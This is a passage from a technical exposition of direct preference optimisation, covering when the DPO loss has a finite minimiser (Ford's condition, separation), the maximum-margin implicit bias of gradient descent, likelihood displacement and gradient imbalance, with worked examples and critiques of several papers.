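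The difference matters when someone reports the fitted values. A program that stops when the slope in each parameter falls below 0.001 returns a margin of 4.6 after about 5,100 steps. With a threshold of 0.0001, it returns 6.9 after about 50,000. Both margins depend more on the stopping rule than on the annotators. *Computationally efficient likelihood inference in exponential families* (2018) calls such an output an apparent estimate and identifies it by its near-zero Fisher information, the expected curvature of the log-likelihood. In the example, the curvature with respect to the margin is $\sigma(m)(1-\sigma(m))$, which is 0.16 at the population minimiser but only 0.01 at a margin of 4.6 and 0.001 at 6.9.

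### Ford's condition

For more than two responses, statisticians settled the question long before language models, for taste tests and sports leagues. Lester Ford proved in 1957, as Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, recount, that the estimates all exist if and only if nobody can divide the competitors into two groups such that the first group won every game between the groups. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) puts the condition in terms of a graph. Draw an arrow from each response to every response that it has beaten at least once. A finite and unique maximum-likelihood solution exists exactly when this graph of wins is strongly connected, meaning that one can travel from any response to any other by following arrows. (Uniqueness requires fixing the additive constant that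 comparisons cannot reveal.)

Suppose the responses split into two groups, and the first group won every comparison between them. Adding the same constant to every reward in the first group leaves margins within each group unchanged and raises every margin between the groups. The loss falls however large the constant already is, so it has no minimiser. If the two groups were never compared, the loss stays flat, and any minimiser it has is not unique. Now suppose the graph is strongly connected, and move the rewards in any direction that changes their differences. At least one of the fastest-rising responses has lost to a response that rises more slowly, so the margin of that comparison falls without limit and the loss goes to infinity. Because the loss is convex and goes to infinity in every such direction, it has a minimiser.

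The comparison graph, which ignores who won, can be connected even when the graph of wins is not strongly connected. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) stresses that connectedness alone does not guarantee a solution. For example, if A beats B and B beats C, the comparisons link all three responses, but no arrow in the graph of wins leads back to A, so the loss has no minimiser. Adding one label that prefers C to A completes a cycle, and the minimiser is then finite, with all three rewards equal.

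A consistent ranking therefore never has a finite solution. An annotator who puts four responses in order supplies six comparisons, and the higher-ranked response wins each one. The estimates can be finite only if the comparisons conflict, so that every response loses at least once, directly or through a chain of comparisons, to a response it has also beaten.

Partial separation, which the statistical literature calls quasi-complete separation, lies between the extremes. Butler and Whelan give a procedure for this case that checks, for each pair of responses, whether a path of wins leads from one to the other. If paths lead both ways, the fitted preference probability lies strictly between 0 and 1. If a path leads only one way, the fitted probability is 1. If there is no path in either direction, the data do not determine the probability. Finding all the paths takes a number of operations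 proportional to the cube of the number of responses.

All of these outcomes can occur in a dataset of just four labels: A over B, B over A, A over C, and A over D. The fitted probability that A beats B is 0.5. The fitted probabilities that A beats C and that A beats D approach 1 as their margins grow without limit. The data do not determine how C compares with D. The average loss approaches $\frac{2\log2}{4}\approx0.35$ but never reaches it, so a loss that levels off well above zero does not show that the parameters have settled. Butler and Whelan note that when an iterative fitting procedure reaches its iteration limit, it is usually because some of the estimates do not exist.

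We can check Ford's condition only after collecting the labels, so planning a dataset requires conditions under which it will probably hold. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* attributes the first such conditions to Simons and Yao in 1999. For designs that compare every pair, they required enough comparisons and competitors whose strengths do not differ too much. The second requirement matters because a response with a far higher reward than its rivals will seldom lose, and until it does, its estimate is infinite. The 2021 paper extends the result to arbitrary comparison graphs, with a condition on the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix. The unlimited-data argument for DPO in the previous section met Ford's condition automatically, since it assumed that every pair appears and that each side sometimes wins.

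### Repeated labels and new prompts

A tabular policy has separate parameters for each prompt, so Ford's condition applies to each prompt separately. On every prompt, each group of responses linked by comparisons must be strongly connected. For a group of two, this means each response must have beaten the other at least once.

If $k$ annotators label a pair independently and each prefers A with probability 0.8, they all agree with probability $0.8^k+0.2^k$. This is 100 per cent for one label, 52 per cent for three and 11 per cent for ten. Ten labels per pair would be generous by the standards of current datasets, yet about 107 of 1,000 such pairs would still have unanimous labels, and so a margin with no finite optimum. We would need 45 labels per pair to be 95 per cent sure that all 1,000 have a minimiser. This number rises when annotators agree more, because dissent is rarer. At a preference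 rate of 0.95, it is more than 190.

Adding prompts with one label each does not help a tabular model, because each new prompt has its own parameters and its only label is trivially unanimous. On about a fifth of the prompts, that label favours B, and gradient descent then drives the policy towards B, which the ideal policy would almost never produce. This share stays near 20 per cent whether the dataset has a thousand rows or a billion. For this kind of model, the theorem requires the number of labels on each pair to go to infinity.

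Sharing parameters across prompts can make a finite minimiser more likely. Suppose that every prompt comes with a longer and a shorter answer, that annotators prefer the longer one with probability 0.8, and that the policy has a single parameter for length, which it applies to all prompts. One label on each of $n$ prompts is then equivalent to $n$ labels on one pair. The sample is separable only if all the labels point the same way, which has a probability of 11 per cent for ten prompts and about one in 70,000 for fifty. As the number of prompts grows, the fitted margin approaches $\log4$, in agreement with the infinite-data theorem. This agreement depends on the single parameter describing the annotators correctly. If they cared about length on some prompts and not on others, the estimate would still be finite, but it would approach an average.

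### Separation with shared features

Log-linear policies lie between these two cases. Let $z_i$ be the difference between the features of the preferred and the rejected response in record $i$, so that a change of parameters in direction $v$ changes the margin in proportion to $v\cdot z_i$. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, set out the classical conditions for logistic regression, which carry over directly:

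- Complete separation: some $v$ has $v\cdot z_i>0$ for every record. The loss tends to zero, and no minimiser exists.
- Partial separation: some $v$ has $v\cdot z_i\ge0$ for every record, with equality for some records but not all, and no $v$ separates the sample completely. The loss tends to a positive number, and no minimiser exists.
- Overlap: every $v$ that changes any margin raises at least one and lowers at least one. A minimiser exists.

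Albert and Anderson proved in 1984 that partial separation also rules out a minimiser. Ford's condition is the special case in which $z_i$ has a 1 for the winner, a $-1$ for the loser and zeros elsewhere. For general features, a linear program can test for separation by maximising the sum of $v\cdot z_i$, with every term at least 0 and every entry of $v$ between $-1$ and 1. A positive maximum means that the sample is separable.

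Candès and Sur calculate how much data is needed for overlap when the features are normally distributed and the number of features $p$ and the number of samples $n$ grow in a fixed ratio $p/n$. The probability that a minimiser exists approaches one if this ratio is below a threshold and zero if it is above. If the labels are coin flips unrelated to the features, the threshold is $\frac12$, which Thomas Cover had already derived in the 1960s. In simulations with 4,000 samples and balanced random labels, a minimiser existed in every trial with a ratio below 0.5. The threshold falls as the labels depend more strongly on the features, and it approaches zero as the signal becomes infinitely strong. For preference learning, this means that a log-linear policy needs at least two comparisons per feature for a minimiser to exist, and more when annotators have clear preferences.

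Real features are not normally distributed, so the exact threshold need not apply to a language model. But no distributional assumption is needed when there are at least as many features as comparisons and the vectors $z_i$ are linearly independent. The equations $v\cdot z_i=1$ then have a solution, so the sample is completely separable whatever the labels are. A model with billions of parameters and 170,000 comparisons is far into this regime if its margins respond to the parameters at all flexibly. Networks are not linear, and a bounded output layer or a restricted set of trainable weights could prevent the margins from growing indefinitely. Without some such limit, parameter sharing alone does not give the loss a finite minimiser.

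### Minimisers that ignore the preferred response

Fisch and colleagues analyse the separable case for policies, assuming that no two preference pairs share a response and that the policy has one parameter for each response. The margins can then vary independently, and the loss on each pair approaches zero only as its margin goes to infinity. They show in their first proposition that, for any $\beta>0$, the probability ratio of the preferred to the rejected response, relative to the reference policy, is infinite at every global minimiser of the DPO loss.

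Their corollary shows that, if the reference policy gives every response a probability strictly between 0 and 1, a policy minimises the loss if and only if it gives zero probability to all the rejected responses and some positive probability to each preferred one. That positive probability can be arbitrarily small. Suppose there are three responses, A, B and C, and a single label preferring A to B. A policy that always writes A has zero loss, but so does one that writes A once in a million attempts and otherwise writes C, which no annotator has seen. When the data had unlimited labels but still left out C, the loss at least fixed the odds of A against B, whereas here it requires only that those odds be infinite.

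The proposition's global minimisers are consistent with Ford's theorem that none exists, because the proposition allows probabilities of zero. A loss over all probability distributions, including those with zeros, attains its minimum. A softmax with finite scores cannot produce a zero, so a trained model can only approach these minimising policies. An algorithm that works with strengths $e^{r}$ instead of rewards can reach a strength of zero. In Ford's fixed-point method, as Butler and Whelan give it, each updated strength is proportional to the number of wins, so if the only label prefers A to B, the first update sets the strength of B to zero.

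The existence of bad minimisers does not imply that gradient descent reaches them. With one free score per response, training on A over B raises the score of A, lowers that of B and does not change that of C, so the policy ends up writing A. Fisch and colleagues therefore add a case in which responses share parameters. Their bag-of-words policy has one score per token and ignores word order. Let the vocabulary be $u$, $v$ and $w$, the preferred response $uv$ and the rejected one $vv$. The two differ by one $u$ and one $v$, so every step raises the score of $u$ and lowers that of $v$ by the same amount. These changes cancel in the product for $uv$, but the normalising constant grows, so the probability of $uv$ falls. With $\beta=0.1$ and step size 1, it falls from 11 per cent to 1.4 per cent in about 45 steps, while the probability of $uu$, which is not in the data, rises from 11 to 75 per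 cent. The loss falls throughout. Fisch and colleagues prove more generally that, for responses of equal length, an upper bound on the preferred response's probability never rises during training, and probability moves towards sequences made up only of the token that most distinguishes the preferred response from the rejected one.

Changing $\beta$ does not prevent this, even though $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for leaving the reference policy. With unlimited labels, $\beta$ determines the ideal log-probability ratio, which is $(\log 4)/\beta$ in the running example. On a separable sample, the reward difference is infinite, so dividing it by any $\beta$ still gives an infinite ratio. The KL penalty cannot compensate, because it is only $\beta\log2$ even when all probability moves from the uniform policy to A.

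The parameter $\beta$ still controls the speed, as Fisch and colleagues note. On one label with step size 1, pushing the probability of B below one in a million takes about 1,430 steps at $\beta=0.01$, 220 at $\beta=0.1$ and 500,000 at $\beta=1$. The number of steps falls and then rises because a small $\beta$ makes each step small, while a large $\beta$ makes the gradient fade sooner. Even at $\beta=1$, gradient descent passes the ideal policy on the second step. A large $\beta$ can therefore keep the policy close to the reference policy in a training run of practical length, but the regularisation then depends partly on the number of steps.

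Fisch and colleagues concede that their assumption of disjoint pairs and free parameters is simplistic, but argue that scarce labels and large networks bring real training close to it. By Ford's theorem, any set of labels without a cycle has the same effect, even if the pairs are not disjoint. However, the size of a network does not determine how far along the path a run of a few thousand steps will get.

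### A claimed condition for DPO to match RLHF

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the link between DPO and its ideal policy is weaker than the standard theorem says, even before questions of sample size. Write $\delta_\pi$ for the log-probability ratio $\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}$ and $\Delta r$ for the true reward difference. The ideal policy has

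$$\delta_{\pi^*}=\delta_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}.$$

If the reference policy strongly favours the rejected response, $\delta_{\pi^*}$ can be negative, which means the ideal policy still ranks the rejected response above the preferred one. Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF optimise equivalent objectives if and only if $\delta_{\pi^*}>0$ for every pair in the data.

This contradicts the result in the previous section, where $\pi^*$ minimised the population loss for any reference policy with full support. The loss depends on the margin, and the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$ plays no part. The disagreement comes down to one step in their proof of the "only if" half. They take a pair that violates the condition and tilt the ideal policy slightly towards $y_w$, which raises $\delta$ by $2\varepsilon$. They then compute the change in loss as

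$$p_0\,\log\frac{\sigma(\Delta r)}{\sigma(\Delta r+2\beta\varepsilon)}<0,$$

where $p_0$ is the frequency of the record with $y_w$ as winner. Since the loss falls, they conclude that $\pi^*$ was not its minimum.

The calculation leaves out the labels where annotators chose $y_l$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, these are a fraction $1-p$ of the labels on the pair, with $p=\sigma(\Delta r)$, and the tilt increases the loss on them. Across both kinds of label, the tilt changes the average loss per label by $\mathrm{KL}\big(p\,\|\,\sigma(\Delta r+2\beta\varepsilon)\big)$, which is positive, so $\pi^*$ remains the minimiser.

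In the running example, suppose the reference policy has a log-probability ratio of $-20$ for A over B. With a true preference rate of 0.8 and $\beta=0.1$, the ideal ratio is $-20+13.9=-6.1$, which violates the condition. Tilting the ideal policy with $\varepsilon=1$ raises the margin from 1.39 to 1.59. This lowers the average loss by 0.030 through the labels for A and raises it by 0.033 through the labels for B, for a net increase of 0.003. If the sample contains only labels for A, the same tilt lowers the loss.

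The proof therefore applies to samples in which every recorded label on the pair favours the same response. But the calculation never uses the violated inequality, so the same tilt also lowers the loss when the reference policy is uniform and the ideal policy ranks A first. On such samples, $\pi^*$ fails to minimise the DPO loss whether or not the condition holds. The "if" half of the proof concerns a different loss. It shows that $\pi^*$ is optimal by relying on its match to the Bradley–Terry probabilities, which makes it optimal only when labels occur in those proportions. The equivalence therefore needs no condition on the sign of $\delta_{\pi^*}$ for the population loss, and fails for one-sided labels whatever the sign. An appendix to the paper comes close to this conclusion. It states that the algebra linking rewards to policies holds for either sign, and it places the DPO optimum at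 $\delta=\infty$, which is the optimum for one-sided labels.

Yang and colleagues make a related slip in their finite-sample assumptions for a modified method. They assume that the largest error in any estimated preference probability shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of samples. This is right when a fixed set of pairs is labelled repeatedly. But with one label per pair, each estimated probability is 0 or 1, so if the true probability is 0.8, the error on every pair is at least 0.2 however large $N$ is.

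The paper's underlying concern still holds despite these objections. An ideal policy can rank a rejected response above the preferred one, which users may well not want. RLHF has the same ideal policy, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, so the fault lies in the shared objective. They report that 45.5 per cent of the pairs in a widely used dataset violate their condition for Meta's open model Llama-3-8B-Instruct at $\beta=0.1$. This figure depends on the scale of the rewards. Their average $\Delta r/\beta$ is 0.20, so the average reward difference is 0.02. On the log-odds scale that the condition presupposes, a difference of 0.02 would mean that annotators choose the preferred response only 50.5 per cent of the time. The reward scores are probably not on that scale, and with larger rewards fewer pairs would violate the condition.

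They also argue that gradient descent can become trapped where the margin has grown but $\delta_\pi$ is still negative, because the gradient weakens as the margin grows. On one-sided labels the gradient never vanishes, so gradient descent eventually makes $\delta_\pi$ positive, but this can take many steps. In the two-parameter example with step size 1, a policy that starts at a ratio of $-20$ needs about 420 steps to rank A first. From $-47$, about one standard deviation in their data, it needs about 5,700. From $-100$ it needs about 1.1 million, so no realistic run would be long enough for the worst pairs.

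Their experiments fit this reading. They made the reference policy worse by training it on rejected responses. Starting from there, DPO had a length-adjusted win rate of only 15 to 17 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges the answers. Their alternative, Constrained Preference Optimization, reached 24 to 28 per cent. This is evidence that a poor reference policy harms DPO, but not that DPO's population loss has a different minimiser. The alternative subtracts a positive amount from each margin before applying the logistic loss, which keeps the gradient strong for longer. Its loss still decreases as any margin grows, so it has no minimiser on separable data either.

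## Which solution gradient descent approaches

When the DPO loss has no minimiser, the parameters do not converge under gradient descent, but their direction does. A separable sample usually allows many directions along which the loss falls to zero, and these can lead to very different policies. The tendency of gradient descent to approach one of them is called its implicit bias. For log-linear policies, a theorem identifies this direction exactly.

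### The maximum-margin direction

Let $w$ be the change in a log-linear policy's parameters since the reference policy, and let $z_i$ be the feature difference in record $i$ as before, now multiplied by $\beta$, so that the margin is $w\cdot z_i$ and the total loss is $\sum_i\log(1+e^{-w\cdot z_i})$. Suppose that the sample is completely separable. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent with a small enough fixed step size then follows

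$$w(t)=\hat w\log t+\rho(t),\qquad \hat w=\arg\min_w\|w\|^2\ \text{ subject to }\ w\cdot z_i\ge1\text{ for all }i,$$

from any starting point. The remainder $\rho(t)$ stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows no faster than $\log\log t$ for the rest. Because $\log t$ outgrows it, the direction of $w(t)$ converges to that of $\hat w$. Among all parameter vectors of a given length, the one in this direction has the largest possible smallest margin, although nothing in the loss asks for that. Changing $\beta$ multiplies every $z_i$ by the same factor, so it does not affect the direction.

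The proof starts from the fact that the loss has no stationary point, because the loss keeps falling along any separating direction. With small steps, the gradient must still tend to zero, which is possible only if every margin tends to infinity.

For large margins, $\sigma(-m)$ is close to $e^{-m}$, so each step is close to $\eta\sum_i e^{-w\cdot z_i}z_i$. A record whose margin exceeds the smallest by 5 has less than 1 per cent of the weight of the record with the smallest margin. As $w$ grows along a fixed direction, these gaps widen without limit, and eventually only the records with the smallest margins, the support vectors, contribute. The limiting direction is therefore a sum of their $z_i$ with non-negative coefficients. This is the optimality condition for the problem that defines $\hat w$, and that problem has only one solution, so the limiting direction is that of $\hat w$. The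 margins grow like $\log t$ because the steps shrink like $1/t$, as with a single label. A full proof also requires showing that a limiting direction exists and controlling the remainder.

Two records are enough to show how slowly the direction settles. In the first, the preferred response is one unit more accurate than the rejected one, and in the second it is two units more polite. With $\beta=1$, we have $z_1=(1,0)$ and $z_2=(0,2)$. At the start both records have the same weight, so the parameter for politeness grows twice as fast as the one for accuracy. But $\hat w=(1,\tfrac12)$, so in the limit accuracy has twice the weight of politeness. For small steps, with $t$ the number of steps times the step size, the two margins satisfy

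$$m_1+e^{m_1}-1=t,\qquad m_2+e^{m_2}-1=4t.$$

The ratio of the accuracy parameter to the politeness parameter starts at 0.5 and passes 1 at $t\approx4.3$. It is 1.66 at $t=1{,}000$, when the total loss is about 0.001, and only 1.82 at $t=1{,}000{,}000$. If one response in a new pair is one unit more accurate and the other is 1.9 units more polite, the limiting direction favours the more accurate one. Gradient descent still ranks the more polite one first until $t$ reaches about 270 billion.

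This agrees with the general rates that Soudry and colleagues derive. The loss falls like $1/t$, but for almost all datasets the distance to the limiting direction falls only like $1/\log t$. A tiny training loss therefore does not show that the policy has reached the maximum-margin direction.

The result also depends on the optimiser. In Soudry and colleagues' experiments, adding momentum or sampling the data at random did not change the limiting direction, but using Adam did. After two million passes over a simple dataset, Adam fitted every label but had not converged to the maximum-margin direction. The original DPO runs used RMSprop, which rescales steps much as Adam does, so the theorem does not describe them even if one treats the policy as log-linear.

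### The theorem applied to DPO on a network

A network's margins are not linear in its parameters, but they are nearly linear for small changes. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, use this approximation, the neural tangent kernel regime, to carry the theorem over to DPO. They replace each margin by

$$m_i(\theta)\approx\langle\Phi_i,\theta-\theta_0\rangle,\qquad \Phi_i=\beta\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\theta_0}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)\big],$$

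where $\theta_0$ are the parameters of the reference policy. They also assume that some parameter change gives every pair a positive linearised margin. The problem is then the one above with $\Phi_i$ in place of $z_i$, and the update turns towards the maximum-margin direction. Its total size is a sum $\sum_iA_i\Phi_i$, in which $A_i$ is the weight $\sigma(-m_i)$ accumulated over training.

They argue from this that only a few preference pairs determine the direction. The number of support pairs is at most $\lambda_{\max}/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the largest minimum margin that an update of length one can achieve and $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products $\langle\Phi_i,\Phi_j\rangle$. This bound is correct, but the assumptions of their main theorem do not guarantee its claim that support pairs are few compared with the $n$ pairs in the data. In a tabular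 policy with one labelled pair per prompt, the vectors $\Phi_i$ are orthogonal and have equal length, so every pair is a support pair and the bound equals $n$. The support set can be small only when the gradients of different pairs overlap strongly.

In their measurements, the gradients did overlap. For GPT-2 models trained on 100 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, the bound allows at most 14 support pairs at 124 million parameters and 11 at 355 million. With 1,000 pairs, the 10 per cent of pairs with the largest accumulated weight held 11 per cent of the total after one pass over the data and 40 to 44 per cent after 1,000 passes. For models trained on the UltraFeedback dataset, that share rose within three passes from about 11 per cent to 52 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 44 per cent for Mistral-7B-Instruct.

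Concentrated weights are weak evidence that gradient descent is approaching the maximum-margin direction, because any loss whose gradient fades as the margin grows will put more weight on pairs that are slow to fit. In the example with accuracy and politeness, both records are support vectors, yet the accuracy record has 77 per cent of the accumulated weight at $t=1{,}000$. Sasaki and Sato also caution that the linear approximation may not hold throughout the training of a large model.

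In their GPT-2 Medium run on 100 pairs, the margins grew while the model became far less likely to write the responses that annotators had chosen, an effect the theorem does not address. Between the first and the thousandth pass, the average log-probability fell from $-247$ to $-308$ for the preferred responses and from $-259$ to $-437$ for the rejected ones.

### One label and three responses

A preferred response can lose probability because the loss depends only on margins between compared responses, while the policy distributes probability over all responses. In a log-linear policy, $\pi(y)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{w\cdot\phi(y)}$, where $\phi(y)$ are the features of $y$. As $w$ grows in the direction $\hat w$, all the probability moves to whichever response has the highest $\hat w\cdot\phi(y)$, even if annotators never saw it.

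The earlier sample has three responses and a single label preferring A to B, with a uniform reference policy and $\beta=0.1$. A tabular policy moves towards A, because training does not change the score of C. A second policy has a single parameter $\theta$, and the score of each response is $\theta$ times a fixed feature, which is 1 for A, 0 for B and 2 for C. The probabilities of A, B and C are therefore in the ratio $e^\theta:1:e^{2\theta}$. The table compares the two policies at equal values of the loss.

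| Log-probability ratio of A to B | Loss | Tabular: A | Tabular: C | Shared parameter: A | Shared parameter: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 3 | 0.55 | 79% | 18% | 4.7% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.31 | 99% | 0.7% | 0.005% | 99.995% |
| 50 | 0.007 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With step size 1, the tabular policy reaches the second row after about 33 steps and the shared-parameter policy after about 65, when $\theta=3$. In both cases, gradient descent drives the same loss to zero and the maximum-margin theorem holds. With a single shared parameter, the only way to separate A from B is to increase that parameter, which favours C even more. Both limiting policies are among the degenerate minimisers that Fisch and colleagues describe, and the parameterisation determines which one gradient descent approaches.

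When a prompt has several comparisons, even a tabular policy can come to favor one response over another without evidence that annotators prefer it. Suppose annotators prefer A to B, C to D and C to E, and compare nothing else. The maximum-margin scores are, up to a common factor, $\frac12$ for A, $-\frac12$ for B, $\frac23$ for C and $-\frac13$ for both D and E. C's score grows faster than A's because C appears in more comparisons, so the policy ends up always writing C, even though no annotator judged C better than A.

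### When the preferred response loses probability

For a single pair, one can calculate when a small DPO step lowers the probability of the preferred response. Write $g_w$ and $g_l$ for the gradients of the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. The step moves the parameters along $g_w-g_l$, so it changes $\log\pi(y_w\mid x)$ in proportion to

$$g_w\cdot(g_w-g_l)=\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l.$$

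The preferred response loses probability when the inner product of its gradient and the rejected response's gradient exceeds the squared length of its own gradient. *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (2024) calls this coupling "gradient entanglement" and derives such conditions for a range of margin-based losses. Since an inner product cannot exceed the product of the two lengths, the preferred response can lose probability only if the rejected response has the longer gradient.

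In a tabular policy the expression equals $1-\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)$, which is positive, so training on a single comparison always raises the preferred response's probability. In the shared-parameter policy, each gradient is the response's feature minus the policy's average feature. At $\theta=3$ the average is 1.95, so the gradients are $-0.95$ for A and $-1.95$ for B. The product of the two gradients (1.85) exceeds the square of A's gradient (0.90), so the expression is negative and A loses probability.

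*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect likelihood displacement. It occurs when training lowers both the loss and the average log-probability of the preferred responses. The paper calls it benign if the probability goes to responses that are about as good, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones, such as responses with the opposite meaning.

Their theory starts from the last layer of a language model. The network turns the text so far into a vector $h$, the hidden embedding, and the score of each possible next token $v$ is $h\cdot W_v$, where $W_v$ is that token's unembedding vector. They treat $h$ and all the vectors $W_v$ as free parameters and follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. For one comparison between two single tokens, with $+$ for the preferred and $-$ for the rejected one, the log-probability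 of the preferred token then changes at a rate proportional to

$$(W_+-\bar W)\cdot(W_+-W_-)+\|h\|^2(1-\pi_++\pi_-),$$

where $\bar W$ is the average unembedding vector under the model's current probabilities. The second term is the tabular expression again and is always positive. Displacement therefore requires the first term to be sufficiently negative. Apart from a shift common to all other tokens, the log-probability of each one changes in proportion to the inner product of its vector with $W_+-W_-$.

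Razin and colleagues emphasise the similarity of the two responses because, with everything else fixed, a larger inner product $W_+\cdot W_-$ pushes the preferred token's probability down. But similarity alone is not enough to make that probability fall. If the two vectors are identical, the first term is zero and the preferred token gains probability. The risk arises when the two vectors share most of their content, so that the small difference between them points in an irrelevant direction. Suppose, for illustration, that the vectors measured only how affirmative a word is, with 0 for "Never", 1 for "No" and 2 for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" would then match the three-response example, and the probability would move to "Yes".

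They observed this outcome in their simplest experiments, which used statements that a model must agree or disagree with in one token. They fine-tuned each model on the preferred tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. The table shows the largest fall in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
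|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | Variants of "Yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Variants of "No", but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Variants of "No", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Variants of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Variants of "Sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

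Earlier work had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, conflicts between training examples, long responses or the initial fine-tuning. But displacement occurred even when training on a single prompt with one-token responses, so neither conflicts nor long responses are necessary for it. It also occurred in models without the initial fine-tuning. It occurred with IPO too, so a finite target for the margin does not prevent it.

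### A score for risky pairs, and its test on refusals

For responses of several tokens, the rate of change also depends on inner products between hidden embeddings. In the theorem, each product has a coefficient between $-2$ and 2 that depends on the model's token probabilities. Razin and colleagues found these coefficients to be mostly positive in practice and set them all to one. The result is their centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score,

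$$\mathrm{CHES}=S_+\cdot S_--\|S_+\|^2,$$

where $S_+$ is the sum of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred response, and $S_-$ is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher score predicts more displacement. The formula has the same shape as the condition on $g_w$ and $g_l$ with the sign reversed, and it can be positive only if $S_-$ is longer than $S_+$. Because almost all hidden embeddings in current models have positive inner products, longer rejected responses tend to have higher scores. The score thus partly measures length, and the refusal experiments below use a version that divides by the lengths of the responses.

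To test the score, they ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback, took 512 pairs around each of five percentiles, from the lowest scores to the highest, and trained models on each subset separately. Preferred responses lost more probability in subsets with higher scores, in the same order for every model, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring subset. Two other measures of similarity, the number of edits that turn one response into the other and the inner product of the final hidden embeddings, did not predict displacement, which suggests that the choice of measure matters. Several earlier studies had also attributed displacement to similar pairs, as *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes, but they used different measures of similarity.

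Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two moderately safe models refuse harmful requests more often. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in SORRY-Bench, a collection of unsafe requests. A judge model identified the refusals, which were ranked above other responses, and a reward model broke ties. For more than 70 per cent of the prompts, both responses were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5 to 54.8 per cent for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts.

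No annotator had preferred compliance to refusal. Most labels ranked one refusal above another, and fitting them moved probability away from refusals altogether. Training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores raised refusal rates, and keeping up to 15 per cent worked about as well. Beyond that, refusal rates fell again. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the fall but raised refusals less than filtering did. Low-scoring pairs tended to contain one refusal and one harmful answer, so keeping only such pairs might achieve much of the same benefit without the score. DPO often improves general instruction following, which suggests that displacement is often benign in such settings, and Razin and colleagues do not claim that it is always harmful.

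### Gradient imbalance and the squeezing effect

Another line of work blames an imbalance in DPO's gradient. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, differentiate the loss with respect to the two response probabilities and find

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\pi(y_w\mid x)}\bigg/\frac{\partial\mathcal L}{\partial\pi(y_l\mid x)}=-\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi(y_w\mid x)}.$$

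If the preferred response has probability 20 per cent and the rejected one 1 per cent, the derivative for the rejected response is 20 times larger than the derivative for the preferred one. They conclude that DPO concentrates on rejected responses, whereas the reward-model loss of RLHF is balanced.

The conclusion depends on the choice of variable, because gradient descent changes parameters and the probabilities change only as a result. Ma and colleagues assume that the scores of different responses have gradients that are similar in length and nearly orthogonal. Their first theorem shows that, under these assumptions, a DPO step raises the preferred score and lowers the rejected score by the same amount. If that amount is a small number $\varepsilon$, the probability of the preferred response rises by $0.162\varepsilon$ and that of the rejected one falls by only $0.012\varepsilon$, so the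 preferred response changes about 14 times as much in absolute terms. Their comparison with RLHF also mixes variables, because they differentiate the reward-model loss with respect to rewards. The DPO loss is just as balanced as the reward-model loss when differentiated with respect to its own implied rewards. Assuming orthogonal gradients also excludes the overlap that produces displacement on a single pair.

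Their experiments are more informative about the path of training. One variant, with clipping at 0.3, multiplies the preferred response's part of the gradient by a factor between 1 and 1.3 without changing the loss value. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model trained on a safety dataset, it lowered the average harm score from $-1.94$ with DPO to $-2.55$, where lower is better. Changing only the update rule thus produced a different model. Their main method, Balanced-DPO, reached $-4.13$, but it also changes the loss, so its improvement can't be attributed to the path alone. A symmetric variant that had the highest reward on a toy problem with 20 prompts and 20 responses did no better than DPO on the safety data, with a harm score of $-1.82$.

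An asymmetry does appear inside long responses. At the first token where two responses differ, the model sees the same preceding text for both, and the normalising terms of the softmax cancel. After that point the preceding texts differ, so the terms no longer cancel, and DPO pushes down each rejected token in its own context. If each token's score can change independently, pushing down a token $l$ lowers its score in proportion to $1-\pi_l$ and raises every other token's score in proportion to that token's probability, so the most likely of the other tokens gains the most. For example, if four tokens have probabilities of 60, 30, 9 and 1 per cent, a step of size 1 that pushes down the last token changes them to about 68, 25, 6 and 0.2 per cent. The last token loses less than one percentage point, while the first gains about eight, mostly from the two in between.

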